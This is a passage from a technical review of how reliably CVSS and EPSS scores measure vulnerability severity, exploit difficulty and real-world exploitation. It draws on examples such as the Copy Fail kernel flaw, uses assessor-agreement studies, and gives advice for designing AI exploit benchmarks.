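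OSV's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) lists a local attack of Low complexity that needs an ordinary account but no help from another user, with unchanged scope and High impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. These ratings give the 7.8 score in the table above. Alexander, another contributor to the mailing list, publicly reposted the note in which kernel developer Sasha Levin explained the ratings. Levin chose Low Attack Complexity because a local attacker can build the request and choose the memory layout directly, and would control any race.

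Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195), a Linux kernel flaw from 2016, also lets an ordinary user become root, but exploiting it requires winning a race. FIRST lists winning a race as an example of High Attack Complexity. If an analyst follows that example and otherwise scores Dirty COW the same as Copy Fail, Attack Complexity changes from Low to High. Exploitability then falls from 1.83 to 1.05, and the sum is 6.92, which rounds up to a score of 7.0.

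A race therefore lowers the score by 0.8 points, which reflects the extra obstacle the attacker has to overcome. But the deduction is the same whether a simple loop wins the race within seconds or winning it takes weeks of tuning. An analyst could also apply Levin's reasoning about Copy Fail and argue that a race counts as Low attack complexity if the attacker controls both sides of it and can retry at will. The same flaw would then score 7.8, so a different reading of the definition can change the score by as much as the race does.

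In *Copy Fail and Its Descendants*, a review for the security company VulnCheck, Rice (2026) gives several signs that Copy Fail was easy to exploit once it was public. The finders, who had help from AI, advertised a 732-byte exploit. Within about a month, there were more than 140 valid exploits and over 300 code repositories described as containing one.

Rice points out that the finders shortened the script by compressing part of it and using single-letter names, so its length is a poor measure of the work behind it. More than 85% of the published exploits he and his colleagues reviewed were copies or cosmetic reworkings of the original, which shows that copying it was easy. An agent that has only the description or the patch can't copy the original, so the relevant measure for it is how long the original took to write.

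Rice also offers a closer comparison than the race: CVE-2026-43500, one of the two flaws known together as Dirty Frag. It belongs to the same family as Copy Fail and also leads to root, but he calls it a little more difficult because the attacker has to search for a suitable key by brute force. Because the search runs on the attacker's side and eventually succeeds, an analyst could reasonably call the attack repeatable and rate its attack complexity Low. The two flaws would then have the same vector and the same score of 7.8, neither of which would reflect the extra work.

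### What the designers were trying to do

CVSS was designed to measure severity, not exploit difficulty, so it is unfair to call this a failure. According to Mell and colleagues, a US government advisory council commissioned the system in 2003 to give vendors, analysts and system administrators a common understanding of how severe a vulnerability is. It is open, works for any product, and includes a vector that shows how an analyst arrived at the score. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, says in its guide to version 4.0 that the Base score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk.

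Leaving the attacker's skill out of such a score makes sense, because once one person publishes a working exploit, people who could never have written it can run it. A defender who had put off patching Copy Fail because kernel exploits are hard to write would have been at risk by May. FIRST instead assumes the reasonable worst case. Version 3.1 has an optional adjustment for whether attack code exists, Exploit Code Maturity, but it multiplies the score by between 0.91 and 1, and analysts usually publish only the Base score, which omits it.

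The formula's weights also shouldn't be read as measurements of effort. Members of FIRST's CVSS group sorted real vulnerabilities into levels of severity, then hired mathematicians to find a formula whose scores would match those levels. The Attack Complexity weights, 0.77 for Low and 0.44 for High, were chosen to produce that match. They don't mean that a Low-complexity attack is 1.75 times as easy as a High-complexity one.

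Mell and colleagues tested how well the formula reflects the group's opinions. Twelve of its experts compared the 66 common sets of answers in pairs and judged which was more severe. The researchers combined these judgements into one ranking, then looked for the scores closest to the real CVSS scores that would match the ranking exactly. The real scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. This is good evidence that a Base score captures what its maintainers think about severity. The experts did not compare how long exploits would take to write, so the study does not support using the score to measure that.

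### What version 4.0 changes

FIRST has since revised CVSS, including how it describes exploit difficulty. In version 4.0, Attack Complexity covers only the engineering needed to get around defences, according to a summary on the vulnerability database Vulners. A new metric, Attack Requirements, records whether the attack depends on conditions in the vulnerable system, such as how it is deployed or what happens while it runs. Version 4.0 therefore distinguishes the three obstacles discussed above from one another.

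| Obstacle | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond writing the exploit, as with Copy Fail | Complexity Low | Complexity Low, Requirements None |
| A timing race | Complexity High | Complexity Low, Requirements Present |
| A mitigation that the exploit has to defeat | Complexity High | Complexity High, Requirements None |

The new definition is more useful for measuring difficulty. An analyst who follows it should mark a flaw as High if its exploit has to defeat randomised memory addresses, and an evaluator can use that rating to pick out tasks where mitigations matter. But the rating still has only two values. A flaw is High whether its exploit has to get past one weak mitigation or several strong ones, and a flaw whose exploit is reliable but very hard to write for some other reason, such as the complexity of the faulty code, is still Low.

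Version 4.0 also splits User Interaction into passive and active kinds, replaces Scope with separate impact ratings for other systems, and replaces Exploit Code Maturity with Exploit Maturity, as *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists. Exploit Maturity records whether attackers have used the flaw, a proof of concept is public, or neither has been reported. If the analyst leaves it blank, the score is calculated as if attackers have used the flaw. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification for version 4.0, applies this rule to every Base score, so a Base score alone doesn't show whether an exploit exists.

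A benchmark designer can use Exploit Maturity as a warning that an agent might copy an exploit instead of writing one. If attack code is public, an agent with web access may download it, and a newer model may have been trained on it. The maturity value can change within days, while the work needed to write an exploit from scratch stays the same. Cybersecurity Help's *Improper control of a resource through its lifetime in Linux kernel* (2026), last updated the day after Copy Fail became widely known, lists the maturity as proof of concept. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31431 (GCVE-0-2026-31431)* (2026) includes a CISA assessment that lists exploitation as active.

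Many records have no version 4.0 answers, even for prominent new flaws. A month after publication, *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, still listed Copy Fail's version 4.0 severity as "pending analysis". Scores from versions 3.1 and 4.0 also aren't comparable. INCIBE's guide, *CVSS V4.0*, rescores a flaw that depends on a malicious file being in the right place on a Windows machine, and the score drops from 7.3 to 5.4. Another local flaw, with High Attack Complexity in version 3.1 and Attack Requirements in version 4.0, rises from 7.0 to 7.3. A benchmark that mixes the versions could reverse the order of two flaws solely because the formulas differ.

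### The exploitability part on its own

Mézešová (2017) tried removing impact from the CVSS score in *Attack Path Difficulty*, a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology on cyber exercises, in which teams attack a practice network. Organisers want the routes through the network to be about equally hard, and they need to estimate the difficulty before anyone plays.

Mézešová multiplied the exploitability part of the score by two of the optional adjustments in version 3, which cover whether exploit code exists and how sure people are of the technical details. A low result means the flaw is hard to exploit. To interpret the numbers, she surveyed eight practitioners, six of them penetration testers with over five years' experience, and matched each CVSS answer to the least skilled attacker who could cope with it. Flaws scoring 2.51 to 3.88 are within reach of "script kiddies", who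 run tools they find online. Those scoring 1.01 to 2.50 need a moderately skilled attacker, and anything lower needs a highly skilled one.

This does reverse the order of kernel and web flaws. With a reliable public exploit, a local flaw like Copy Fail scores 1.83, which is in the moderate range, and the remote flaw with no login falls in the easiest range. But the kernel flaw ranks as harder because the attacker needs an account on the machine, which a benchmark gives the agent at the start.

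The weakness is clearer with browser flaws such as CVE-2024-0519, which has an exploitability score of 2.84. If an analyst records that no exploit code exists, a multiplier of 0.91 lowers the score only to 2.58. By this measure, a script kiddie could still exploit the flaw, although specialists failed to exploit it.

The thesis also offers a simpler rule, which takes the highest skill level that any single answer requires. Under this rule the same flaw needs a highly skilled attacker, because somebody has to write the exploit from scratch. That result is much more sensible, and it comes entirely from the answer about whether an exploit exists. The two methods also disagree on one of the thesis's own five example flaws, CVE-2010-0812. It scores 2.55, just inside the script-kiddie range, but the simpler rule puts it at moderate skill. Mézešová suspects that the entry for the exploit code is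 inaccurate and goes with the score.

That number is also odd because the flaw had only an old version 2 rating. For those ratings, she adds a weight for the number of logins the attacker must pass. A flaw that needs no login gets a weight of 0.7, so it appears harder than it would under version 3. Without that weight, the result would be 3.65, far from the boundary.

Attack Complexity is the CVSS metric closest to engineering effort, but it doesn't distinguish between skill levels in her scheme. She read High as meaning that the attacker has to make any effort at all, including looking up a tool online. Script kiddies can do that, so both High and Low map to the lowest skill level, and she suggests that analysts can omit the metric. FIRST defines High more narrowly, as requiring conditions beyond the attacker's control. Her survey also gives only weak support for matching High to script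 kiddies. Only three respondents picked script kiddies when asked which attackers could invest time and effort in running an exploit. When she asked about the same point as a true-or-false statement, the published tally adds up to nine answers from eight people.

Mézešová demonstrated the measure on a sample network but did not check it against how long real teams took. It may still be good enough to spot a route that is far too easy in an exercise where everyone uses existing tools. It can't rank flaws for which the solver has to write the exploit, which most of the harder AI benchmarks require.

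### Using the vector in a benchmark

The vector is more useful to an evaluator than the score. The task's record should include the vector, who supplied it, and the CVSS version. Evaluators can then check the task against the vector's entries for access and user interaction. If the attack needs no login according to the vector, but the agent is given an account anyway, the task may be easier than the real attack. If the vector requires user interaction, the benchmark has to simulate a user who opens the page or file. Without that user, the task may be impossible for reasons unrelated to the exploit.

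A High Attack Complexity rating is a reason to find out what special condition the attack depends on and whether the test environment reproduces it. For example, a timing race may be easier or harder to win inside a container than on an ordinary machine. A Low rating doesn't require this check, but it isn't evidence that the exploit is easy to write.

The vectors are also the quickest way to test a claim that a benchmark was hard because its average CVSS score was high. Anyone can use them to recompute each flaw's exploitability subscore in a spreadsheet. If nearly all the subscores are 3.89, analysts gave the flaws the easiest rating on every exploitability metric, and the high average reflects only the damage the flaws could do.

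## How far assessors and databases agree on a severity score

If a benchmark admits only flaws with a CVSS score of 9.0 or higher, its contents depend on how an analyst answered the eight CVSS questions. A second analyst who answered one differently might change which flaws qualify. Evaluators therefore need to know how repeatable the scores are, even if they use severity only to select tasks and not to measure difficulty.

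### 196 assessors and eight flaws

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who were using CVSS at work in the winter of 2020/21. On average they had used it for 6.5 years, and half rated themselves advanced or expert. The researchers split them at random into two groups and asked each person to score four of eight flaws under version 3.1 from a short description. Six of the flaws were ordinary vulnerabilities, and two were weaknesses that help an attacker but do no damage alone, such as a web server that reveals its version number.

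The study concentrated on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope. Experts in a pilot study had called these answers contentious, and they depend less than the others on details that a short description leaves out. To measure agreement, Wunder and colleagues used Finn's coefficient, which compares the spread of the answers ($s^2$) with the spread that random answers would have:

$$F = 1 - \frac{s^2}{s^2_{\text{random}}}$$

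A value of 1 means everyone gave the same answer, and a value near 0 means the answers were about as scattered as random ones.

| Flaw | Answer | How the assessors split | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, triggered by an image inside a PDF | Attack Vector | about 70% Network, 30% Local | 0.33 |
| Adobe Acrobat, triggered by a malformed PDF | Attack Vector | about 60% Local, 40% Network | 0.21 |
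| Android banking apps that don't check a server's certificate | Attack Vector | about 60% Network, nearly 30% Adjacent | 0.75 |
| Cross-site scripting through a malicious link | User Interaction | 76% Required | 0.25 |
| Cross-site scripting stored on the site | User Interaction | 58% Required | 0.02 |
| Five of the flaws | Scope | about 60% Unchanged, 40% Changed | 0.04 to 0.08 |

Agreement looks much higher for the banking apps than for the rest, mainly because the coefficient treats Attack Vector as an ordered scale. Network and Adjacent are next to each other on that scale, so a disagreement between them counts for less than one between Network and Local.

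The Chrome and Acrobat flaws are the most relevant pair for exploit benchmarks. In both, the victim opens a malicious PDF and the attacker's code runs. FIRST's worked examples list the attack vector as Network for the Chrome flaw and Local for the Acrobat flaw, which gives scores of 8.8 and 7.8. Many assessors didn't follow this distinction, so a one-point gap between a browser flaw and a document-reader flaw may not reflect any difference between the attacks.

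Attack Complexity, the metric closest to exploit difficulty, was not one of the three. *CVSS main survey results* does give raw counts for it on the malicious-link flaw, where 85 of 97 people chose Low and 12 chose High. Applying the same formula to these counts gives a coefficient of 0.56, higher than any in the table except the one for the banking apps. But one in eight assessors chose High even though this is an easy case, since exploiting the flaw doesn't require winning a race condition or getting past memory defences.

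Small disagreements add up in the final rating. NVD scores the malicious-link flaw 6.1 (Medium). Of the 97 assessors, 49 also rated it Medium, 31 High, 11 Critical, three Low and three None. Two assessors picked at random would agree on the severity level only about 37% of the time.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their original flaws again, along with two new ones. Wunder and colleagues report that 68% of them gave a different severity. That figure appears to count anyone who changed at least one of the two ratings, because only 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43%) changed level. Ratings rose about as often as they fell, so the changes look more like noise than like people learning to score more strictly.

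Years of using CVSS had no measurable effect on how often participants gave the answers that FIRST's documents support. Consulting those documents while scoring helped, but about 30% of participants had never read them.

The survey probably overstates how much published scores vary. Wunder and colleagues chose flaws and questions they expected to cause disagreement, and the participants worked alone from a few sentences of description. At work, people usually know the product better, and 55% of respondents said that colleagues always or often review their scores. But the median assessment at work takes five minutes, and NVD's analysts often have little more than the description.

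Most participants agreed that scores differ between assessors, yet about three quarters still found CVSS useful. In their comments, they said it gave them a common language for telling customers how serious a flaw is, and rough guidance on what to fix first. One wrote, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring." Benchmark designers could sensibly take the same view, since the answers to the individual questions are more useful to them than the overall score.

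### The same CVE in two databases

Published scores also disagree, even though the organisations that publish them have more time and information than survey participants. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, collected 44,180 CVEs that had version 3.1 ratings from both NVD and a CNA as of January 2025. NVD and the CNA gave different answers and a different score for 26,931 (61%) of the 43,997 CVEs that could be used in a statistical model.

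Their headline figure, 73%, is the share of CNAs that differ from NVD on at least one answer for half or more of the CVEs they have in common. It is easy to misread as the share of CVEs in dispute.

Zhang and colleagues also publish counts for the 20 CNAs with the most data, which cover 33,831 CVEs. Adding up these counts gives the following rates of disagreement with NVD.

| Answer | Share of CVEs with different answers |
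|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 5% |
| User Interaction | 10% |
| Attack Complexity | 11% |
| Scope | 14% |
| Privileges Required | 18% |
| Integrity impact | 22% |
| Availability impact | 23% |
| Confidentiality impact | 26% |

The answers about damage are disputed most, but between 18% and 44% of these CVEs must have at least one disputed exploitability answer, depending on how often the disputes fall on the same CVEs.

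Disagreement rates vary widely by organisation. Oracle and NVD disagreed on Attack Complexity for 2 of 335 CVEs, while Intel and NVD disagreed for 271 of 540. A benchmark of Intel flaws selected by Attack Complexity would therefore depend mostly on whether the designer used Intel's scores or NVD's.

When a CNA and NVD disagree, which one scores higher is less clear than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They conclude that vendors tend to score 1.2 points higher than NVD in these cases and security researchers 1.1 points lower, but these numbers are regression coefficients that compare one type of CNA with the others. Adding the model's constant of −1.48 puts a vendor about 0.3 points below NVD and a researcher about 2.6 below, in cases where NVD scored first. That would fit what NVD's analysts said in interviews, that they may assume the worst case when a description leaves something out. A Low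 for Attack Complexity can therefore simply reflect missing information.

Other disagreements have good reasons. A Linux distribution may enable a protection by default that the original project doesn't, which makes the same flaw harder to exploit on that distribution. One CVE can also cover several attacks. CVE-2024-20509 covers one attack that requires winning a race condition and another that doesn't, and different organisations score different attacks.

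CVE-2019-5736 shows how little a reader can learn from the total score. This flaw in runC, a tool that runs containers, lets an attacker inside a container take over the host machine. Zhang and colleagues asked two analysts who had carried out the attack to score it, then compared their answers with four published assessments. All the sources agree on six of the eight answers. The scores below are calculated from the published vectors.

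| Source | Attack Complexity | Privileges Required | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUSE | High | Low | 7.5 |
| Red Hat | High | None | 7.7 |
| NVD and Canonical | Low | None | 8.6 |
| The analysts who carried out the attack | Low | High | 7.7 |

Red Hat and the two analysts gave opposite answers but reached the same score. The analysts chose High for Privileges Required because the attack needs root access inside the container. None of the published ratings reflects this requirement. A benchmark team that has built a working exploit is in the same position as the analysts and can correct the ratings for its own tasks, although two people's assessment of one flaw can't show who is generally right.

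Scores can even differ within one organisation. Zhang and colleagues found 159 groups of Microsoft CVEs with identical descriptions, weakness types and affected products. In 75 of the groups, Microsoft rated the CVEs in at least two different ways. Microsoft writes many descriptions from templates, so some of these differences may be correct, but nobody outside the company could work them out from the descriptions.

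### What "the NVD score" means in 2026

A page in NVD can show a score from NVD's analysts, one from the CNA that issued the record, and one from CISA, which has permission to add data to other organisations' records. NVD aimed to score every CVE itself until 15 April 2026, when NIST ended this practice after submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). NIST staff added details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, more than in any previous year, but still fell behind.

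NVD now prioritises flaws that are listed in the KEV catalogue, affect software that the federal government uses, or affect software that a presidential order classes as critical. It still lists the rest but marks them "Lowest Priority". If the CNA has already supplied a score, NVD no longer routinely adds its own. It has also moved the backlog of CVEs from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and re-analyses a changed record only if it knows that the change matters. Anyone can email NVD to ask for a score.

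By default, then, NVD's analysts now score only priority flaws that arrive without a score. NIST's announcement doesn't include an estimate of how many there are, but they must be a small part of the total, since many CNAs supply scores.

A benchmark filter on "the NVD score" can now mean at least two things. If the designer accepts only scores from NVD's analysts, new flaws will come mostly from government and critical software or from the list of flaws that attackers have already used. Such flaws are more likely to have working public exploits, which an agent may be able to copy. If the designer accepts any score that NVD displays, the cutoff depends on how hundreds of CNAs score flaws. Both filters exclude flaws without a score, although a missing score doesn't mean low severity.

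The choice of score provider could easily change which vulnerabilities qualify for a set like CVE-Bench, where 12 of the 40 tasks involve content management software such as WordPress. Wordfence, which issues many CVEs for WordPress plugins, disagreed with NVD on the User Interaction metric for 957 of 2,132 vulnerabilities. Changing that metric alone lowers a typical score of 9.8 to 8.8, which is below CVE-Bench's cutoff.

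The CVEs that pass a severity filter can also depend on when it is applied. CVE-Bench drew on CVEs from May and June 2024, when NVD's backlog was at its worst. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) cites a count from the middle of that year, when NVD had analysed fewer than 10% of the 12,700 CVEs it had received since February. The same filter could have produced a different list that summer than a year later. Individual scores also change, and the early fall in CVE-2025-68613's score would have removed it from a critical-only benchmark.

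Zhang and colleagues report that agreement has improved, with 16% of CNAs typically differing from NVD in data from February 2025 to March 2026, down from 48% before. However, the comparison counts a CVE as agreement whenever only the CNA has scored it. The figure therefore improves when NVD scores fewer CVEs, so it can't show that assessors have become more consistent. The study also found longer descriptions after 2025, which may have improved consistency a little.

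The CVSS version needs recording for the same reason as the provider. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) compares 113 vulnerabilities that have both version 2 and version 3 scores, and the average rises from 6.37 to 7.55 with no change in the flaws. (Different scoring systems agree even less. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) finds no agreement beyond chance between levels of CVSS and EPSS.)

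### Agreement under version 4.0

CVSS version 4.0 should remove some of the disagreement. It drops Scope, the metric on which the 196 assessors agreed least. It also adds a Passive value for User Interaction, which seems to suit stored cross-site scripting, where people disagreed about whether visiting a page counts as interaction. But it has eleven base metrics instead of eight, which gives assessors more chances to differ. FIRST's CVSS group has already needed several meetings to clarify User Interaction in the new version.

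There is little direct evidence on how consistently assessors score vulnerabilities with CVSS version 4.0. FAU, Wunder's university, invited assessors to take part in a new study of the question in its *Survey on consistency of CVSSv4* (2024). The closest result comes from *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. Eight raters from universities and industry answered the eleven version 4.0 questions and ten others about each threat, and the researchers calculated a severity band from each rater's answers. Pairs of raters had the same band about 92% of the time.

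This agreement is much better than any in the 2020/21 survey, but the result doesn't isolate the effect of version 4.0. The raters practised on two examples first, the bands are coarse enough to hide differences in individual answers, and the agreement figure isn't corrected for chance. Practice examples are worth using with any version.

### Scores assigned by language models

Because NVD provides fewer scores, benchmark designers may want a language model to supply the missing ones. Jafarikhah and colleagues had six models score more than 31,000 CVEs from their descriptions, leaving out the CVE numbers so that the models couldn't simply recall the published ratings. GPT-5, the best overall, matched the published User Interaction answer 89% of the time, compared with 63% for always choosing the most common answer. For Attack Complexity, it matched 84.66% of the time, compared with 83.85%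 for always choosing Low.

GPT-5 added almost nothing on the answer that matters most for exploit difficulty. Newer models might do better, but the obstacle seems to be the descriptions rather than the models, because the six models tended to get the same CVEs wrong and combining their answers barely helped.

Training a model on past ratings improves its agreement with NVD. Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, trained a small model on CVEs from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 36,325 from 2024. It matched NVD on all eight CVSS metrics for 48.8% of them and on seven for another 25.5%. It also labelled 7,568 flaws critical, compared with 4,800 in NVD. Fewer than half of the 7,568 were critical in NVD, so a critical-only benchmark built from the model's predictions would consist mostly of flaws that NVD rates lower.

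Errors of this kind don't average out over a large sample. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), which tests language models on 240 bug reports with vendor-confirmed severity ratings, also finds that the errors are skewed in particular directions. A model can also match a database's score and still be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues retrained an older prediction model and tested it on one CNA at a time, its accuracy on User Interaction fell by about 40% for Wordfence, probably because it had learned NVD's scoring patterns. A benchmark should record a model's score only if it names the model as the provider.

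### Checking the scores in a benchmark

The evaluator should store each flaw's vector, CVSS version, provider and retrieval date. Saving a copy of the whole database is better still. Dixit and colleagues used a dated copy of NVD's data so that later revisions couldn't change their results. If several providers have scored a flaw, the evaluator should choose between them using a rule written before looking at the scores, and keep the other vectors too.

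Two people should then re-score a random sample, or every flaw if there are only about 40. Before scoring, they should agree on how to treat known problem cases, such as malicious files, stored scripts, race conditions and default mitigations, and practise on flaws outside the sample. They should then work separately, from the same information and without seeing the published vectors. They should record their answers before discussing them, because agreement reached through discussion is not evidence of reliability.

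The report should give the agreement for each answer, not just for the score. Raw percentages flatter Attack Complexity because most flaws are Low. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two people rate 40 flaws. Both choose Low for 32 and High for two, and they disagree on the other six, with each choosing High for three. They agree on 85% of the flaws, but because each chose Low for 35 of the 40, they would agree on 78% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.31. With so few flaws, its 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to about 0.8. The list of disputed flaws is therefore more informative than the coefficient, and a reader should get both.

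Finally, the evaluator checks whether the disputes affect which flaws pass the filter by switching each disputed answer to the alternative and recalculating the score. The check has to include rejected flaws, since a different answer could let some of them in. This requires the designer to have kept a list of them.

The evaluator then recalculates the benchmark's results. Suppose an agent solved 10 of 40 tasks, or 25%, and six of the flaws might not belong in the set. Removing those six would lower its score to 12% if it had solved all of them and raise it to 29% if it had solved none. The designers know which tasks the agent solved, so they can report the actual figure. If they claim that success falls as severity rises, they should recalculate the trend with each plausible set of severity scores. If the trend disappears when one or two answers change, the data don't support the claim.

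## Whether severity scores and forecasts match recorded exploitation

A CVSS score could be a poor guide to what attackers do even if two analysts agreed on every answer behind it. Researchers test this by comparing scores with records of which flaws attackers have exploited. Benchmark designers use the same records to argue that their tasks are realistic or hard. The time each exploit took to write would be a better measure of difficulty, but hardly anyone records it.

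### What counts as exploited

Published counts of exploited vulnerabilities differ widely. Google's threat intelligence group recorded 141 between January and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The group had seen attackers exploit 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. Empirical Security, which develops the EPSS model, reports around 12,000 exploited vulnerabilities every month in *Introducing EPSS v4*.

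The EPSS figure includes flaws of any age and uses a looser definition of exploitation. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) counts any recorded attempt, even if it failed or the attacked machine didn't have the flaw. Its evidence came from intrusion-detection systems and honeypots (decoy machines that attract attacks). By this definition, attackers exploited 12,243 of 192,035 CVEs, or 6.4%, between July 2016 and December 2022. Any quoted share of exploited flaws should therefore come with its definition and period.

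These sensors also miss some attacks. Most compare activity with known attack signatures, so they miss attacks that have no signature yet. They detect attacks over a network better than attacks that start on the machine itself, such as those on Linux kernel flaws like Copy Fail. Version 4 of EPSS added data from malware and from security software on individual machines, which should help.

CISA's KEV catalogue is much smaller, with about 0.5% of all CVEs in December 2022. Over the next 30 days, the sensors recorded attempts on 53% of the listed flaws, but those flaws made up only 5.9% of the nearly 8,000 with recorded attempts. A benchmark could therefore describe the same flaw as exploited or unexploited, depending on which source it uses.

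Exploit-DB overlaps little with the record of real attacks. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) compared the 8,122 CVEs in Exploit-DB with 1,277 that the security company Symantec had seen in real attacks. Only 393 appeared in both. About 69% of the attacked CVEs were missing from Exploit-DB, and 95% of the CVEs in Exploit-DB had no recorded attack.

Exploit-DB has also become a less complete record of public exploit code. Jacobs and colleagues counted 196 new entries in 2022, compared with 1,591 exploits published on GitHub. To find out whether an agent could copy an exploit, a benchmark author also has to search GitHub and Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made attacks for penetration testers.

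### How EPSS makes a forecast

EPSS uses this broad definition of exploitation, so it estimates the probability of at least one recorded attempt, successful or not. The first version covered the following year. The developers later shortened the period to 30 days because most companies decide what to patch one cycle at a time.

Jacobs and colleagues gave the version 3 model 1,477 pieces of information about each CVE, including its vendor, weakness type, age and CVSS answers. The inputs also included how often people mentioned the CVE on Twitter, whether it was in KEV, and whether exploit code was available on Exploit-DB, GitHub or Metasploit. The model is a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

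The researchers trained EPSS on a year of data and used it to forecast exploitation in December 2022. A company that patched every CVE with a CVSS score of at least 7 would have covered 82.1% of those with recorded exploitation attempts, but it would have had to patch 58.1% of all CVEs. With EPSS, it could have reached about the same coverage by patching 7.3% of all CVEs. This is strong evidence that EPSS predicts what the sensors detect. Because the same sensors supplied the training data and the test outcomes, the test can't measure how well EPSS predicts attacks they miss.

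EPSS version 5, which FIRST began publishing in June 2026, covers more than 318,000 CVEs and uses a better classifier for published exploit code. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 for how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.025. These are the developer's own figures, and the independent tests described below all used earlier versions.

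### CVSS as a test for exploitation

Allodi and Massacci treated CVSS like a medical test. A score of 6 or more was a positive result, and the "illness" was an attack recorded by Symantec. Sensitivity is then the share of attacked flaws that scored at least 6, and specificity is the share of flaws without a recorded attack that scored below 6:

$$\text{Sensitivity} = P(\text{score} \ge 6 \mid \text{attack recorded})$$

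$$\text{Specificity} = P(\text{score} < 6 \mid \text{no attack recorded})$$

The test used CVSS version 2 and covered three sets of flaws. The smallest contained 114 flaws used by exploit kits, packages of attacks that criminals buy on the black market.

| Set | Flaws | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVD | 49,599 | 78.7% | 44.4% |
| Exploit-DB | 8,122 | 94.4% | 20.3% |
| Exploit kits | 114 | 97.4% | 32.0% |

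CVSS scores carried some information about exploitation. Based on the study's counts, 3.6% of the NVD flaws that scored at least 6 had recorded attacks, compared with 1.3% of those that scored lower. Even among flaws that scored 9 or more, only 8.7% had recorded attacks.

The attacked flaws might also have differed from the rest in ways that distorted the comparison, so Allodi and Massacci ran a case-control study. They repeatedly drew random samples of flaws whose impact ratings matched those of the attacked flaws. In the NVD samples, 5% of the flaws that scored at least 6 had been attacked, compared with 1.4% of the others. The gap was 10.5 percentage points in the Exploit-DB samples and 61.7 in the exploit-kit samples.

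Matching flaws on impact removes much of the variation in CVSS scores, so the score predictably distinguished poorly between the flaws that remained. But the matching is useful for studying difficulty, because the remaining differences come mostly from the exploitability part of the score. That part hardly varied, and almost every flaw in all the sets scored between 8 and 10 out of 10 on it.

The data are old and come from one company's customers. They also leave out most targeted attacks, which a general antivirus product is less likely to detect. The low specificity may therefore be partly due to attacks that Symantec didn't see.

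### Four scoring systems on the same flaws

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* compares CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. SSVC is a scheme for deciding how urgently to patch, and the Exploitability Index is a machine-learning score unrelated to Microsoft's index of the same name. Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four systems.

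The study's finding that CVSS and EPSS levels agree no better than chance overstates how much the two scores disagree. The researchers divided each scale into ten equal bands and checked whether each flaw fell in the same band on both. Most EPSS values are close to zero and most CVSS scores are in the upper half of the scale, so the bands would rarely match even if both scores ranked the flaws in the same order. When the researchers compared rankings instead, they found a weak to moderate correlation.

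Thirteen of the 600 flaws were in KEV. Twelve of them had CVSS scores of 7 or higher, while nine had EPSS values below 0.1 and three had no EPSS value. This doesn't clearly favor CVSS, because its top three bands contained more than half of the 600 flaws and so would have included many of the 13 by chance.

The researchers then looked at all 1,226 flaws in KEV at the time and found the highest monthly EPSS value each had reached before its listing. Only 19.9% had reached 0.5, and 22.4% had no earlier value. They conclude that EPSS is an unreliable predictor of exploitation.

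The missing values are a limitation for defenders, since they get no warning from EPSS about a flaw it hasn't scored. The 0.5 threshold is a less fair test. Suppose EPSS gives 100,000 flaws a 1% chance of exploitation and that estimate is exactly right. Attackers will exploit about 1,000 of them, each with a value of 0.01. To judge the forecast, researchers would also have to look at the flaws that attackers didn't exploit.

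### The same number of picks for CVSS and EPSS

Martinuz and Ceravolo did include those flaws. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication, selected the top 5% by CVSS and the top 5% by EPSS, and counted how many flaws in each group entered KEV in the next 180 days.

| | CVEs from March to December 2025 | CVEs from January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible flaws | 38,368 | 15,141 |
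| Flaws selected by each method | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws that later entered KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, selected by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Of these, selected by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Possible CVSS results with other tie-breaks | 3 to 9 | 1 to 5 |
| CVSS places that depended on the tie-break | 1,678 | 589 |

A random 5% would contain, on average, two of the 40 later KEV entries in the first group and about half of one of the 11 in the second, so both systems did better than chance. EPSS was clearly ahead in the first group, where CVSS would have identified only nine even if every tie had been broken in its favour. In the second group, the systems differed by one flaw, and a different tie-break could have reversed their order. These results therefore favour EPSS, but mostly because of the first group.

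The ties were at a score of 9.8. In the first group, 3,743 flaws had this score but only 1,678 places were available for them, so Martinuz and Ceravolo chose the flaws published earliest. A benchmark designer who selects "the 40 most severe CVEs" may also find many flaws tied at the cutoff, and should then report the rule used to choose among them.

Twenty-one of the 40 later KEV entries in the first group, and six of the 11 in the second, were selected by neither method. The test also excluded flaws that were already in KEV by day 30, so the result applies only to flaws that CISA listed after that. In the first group, 92 flaws were excluded for this reason, more than twice the number that entered later. The result also depends on who supplied the severity scores. When the researchers used only NVD's scores, CVSS selected only one later KEV entry in the first group and none in the second.

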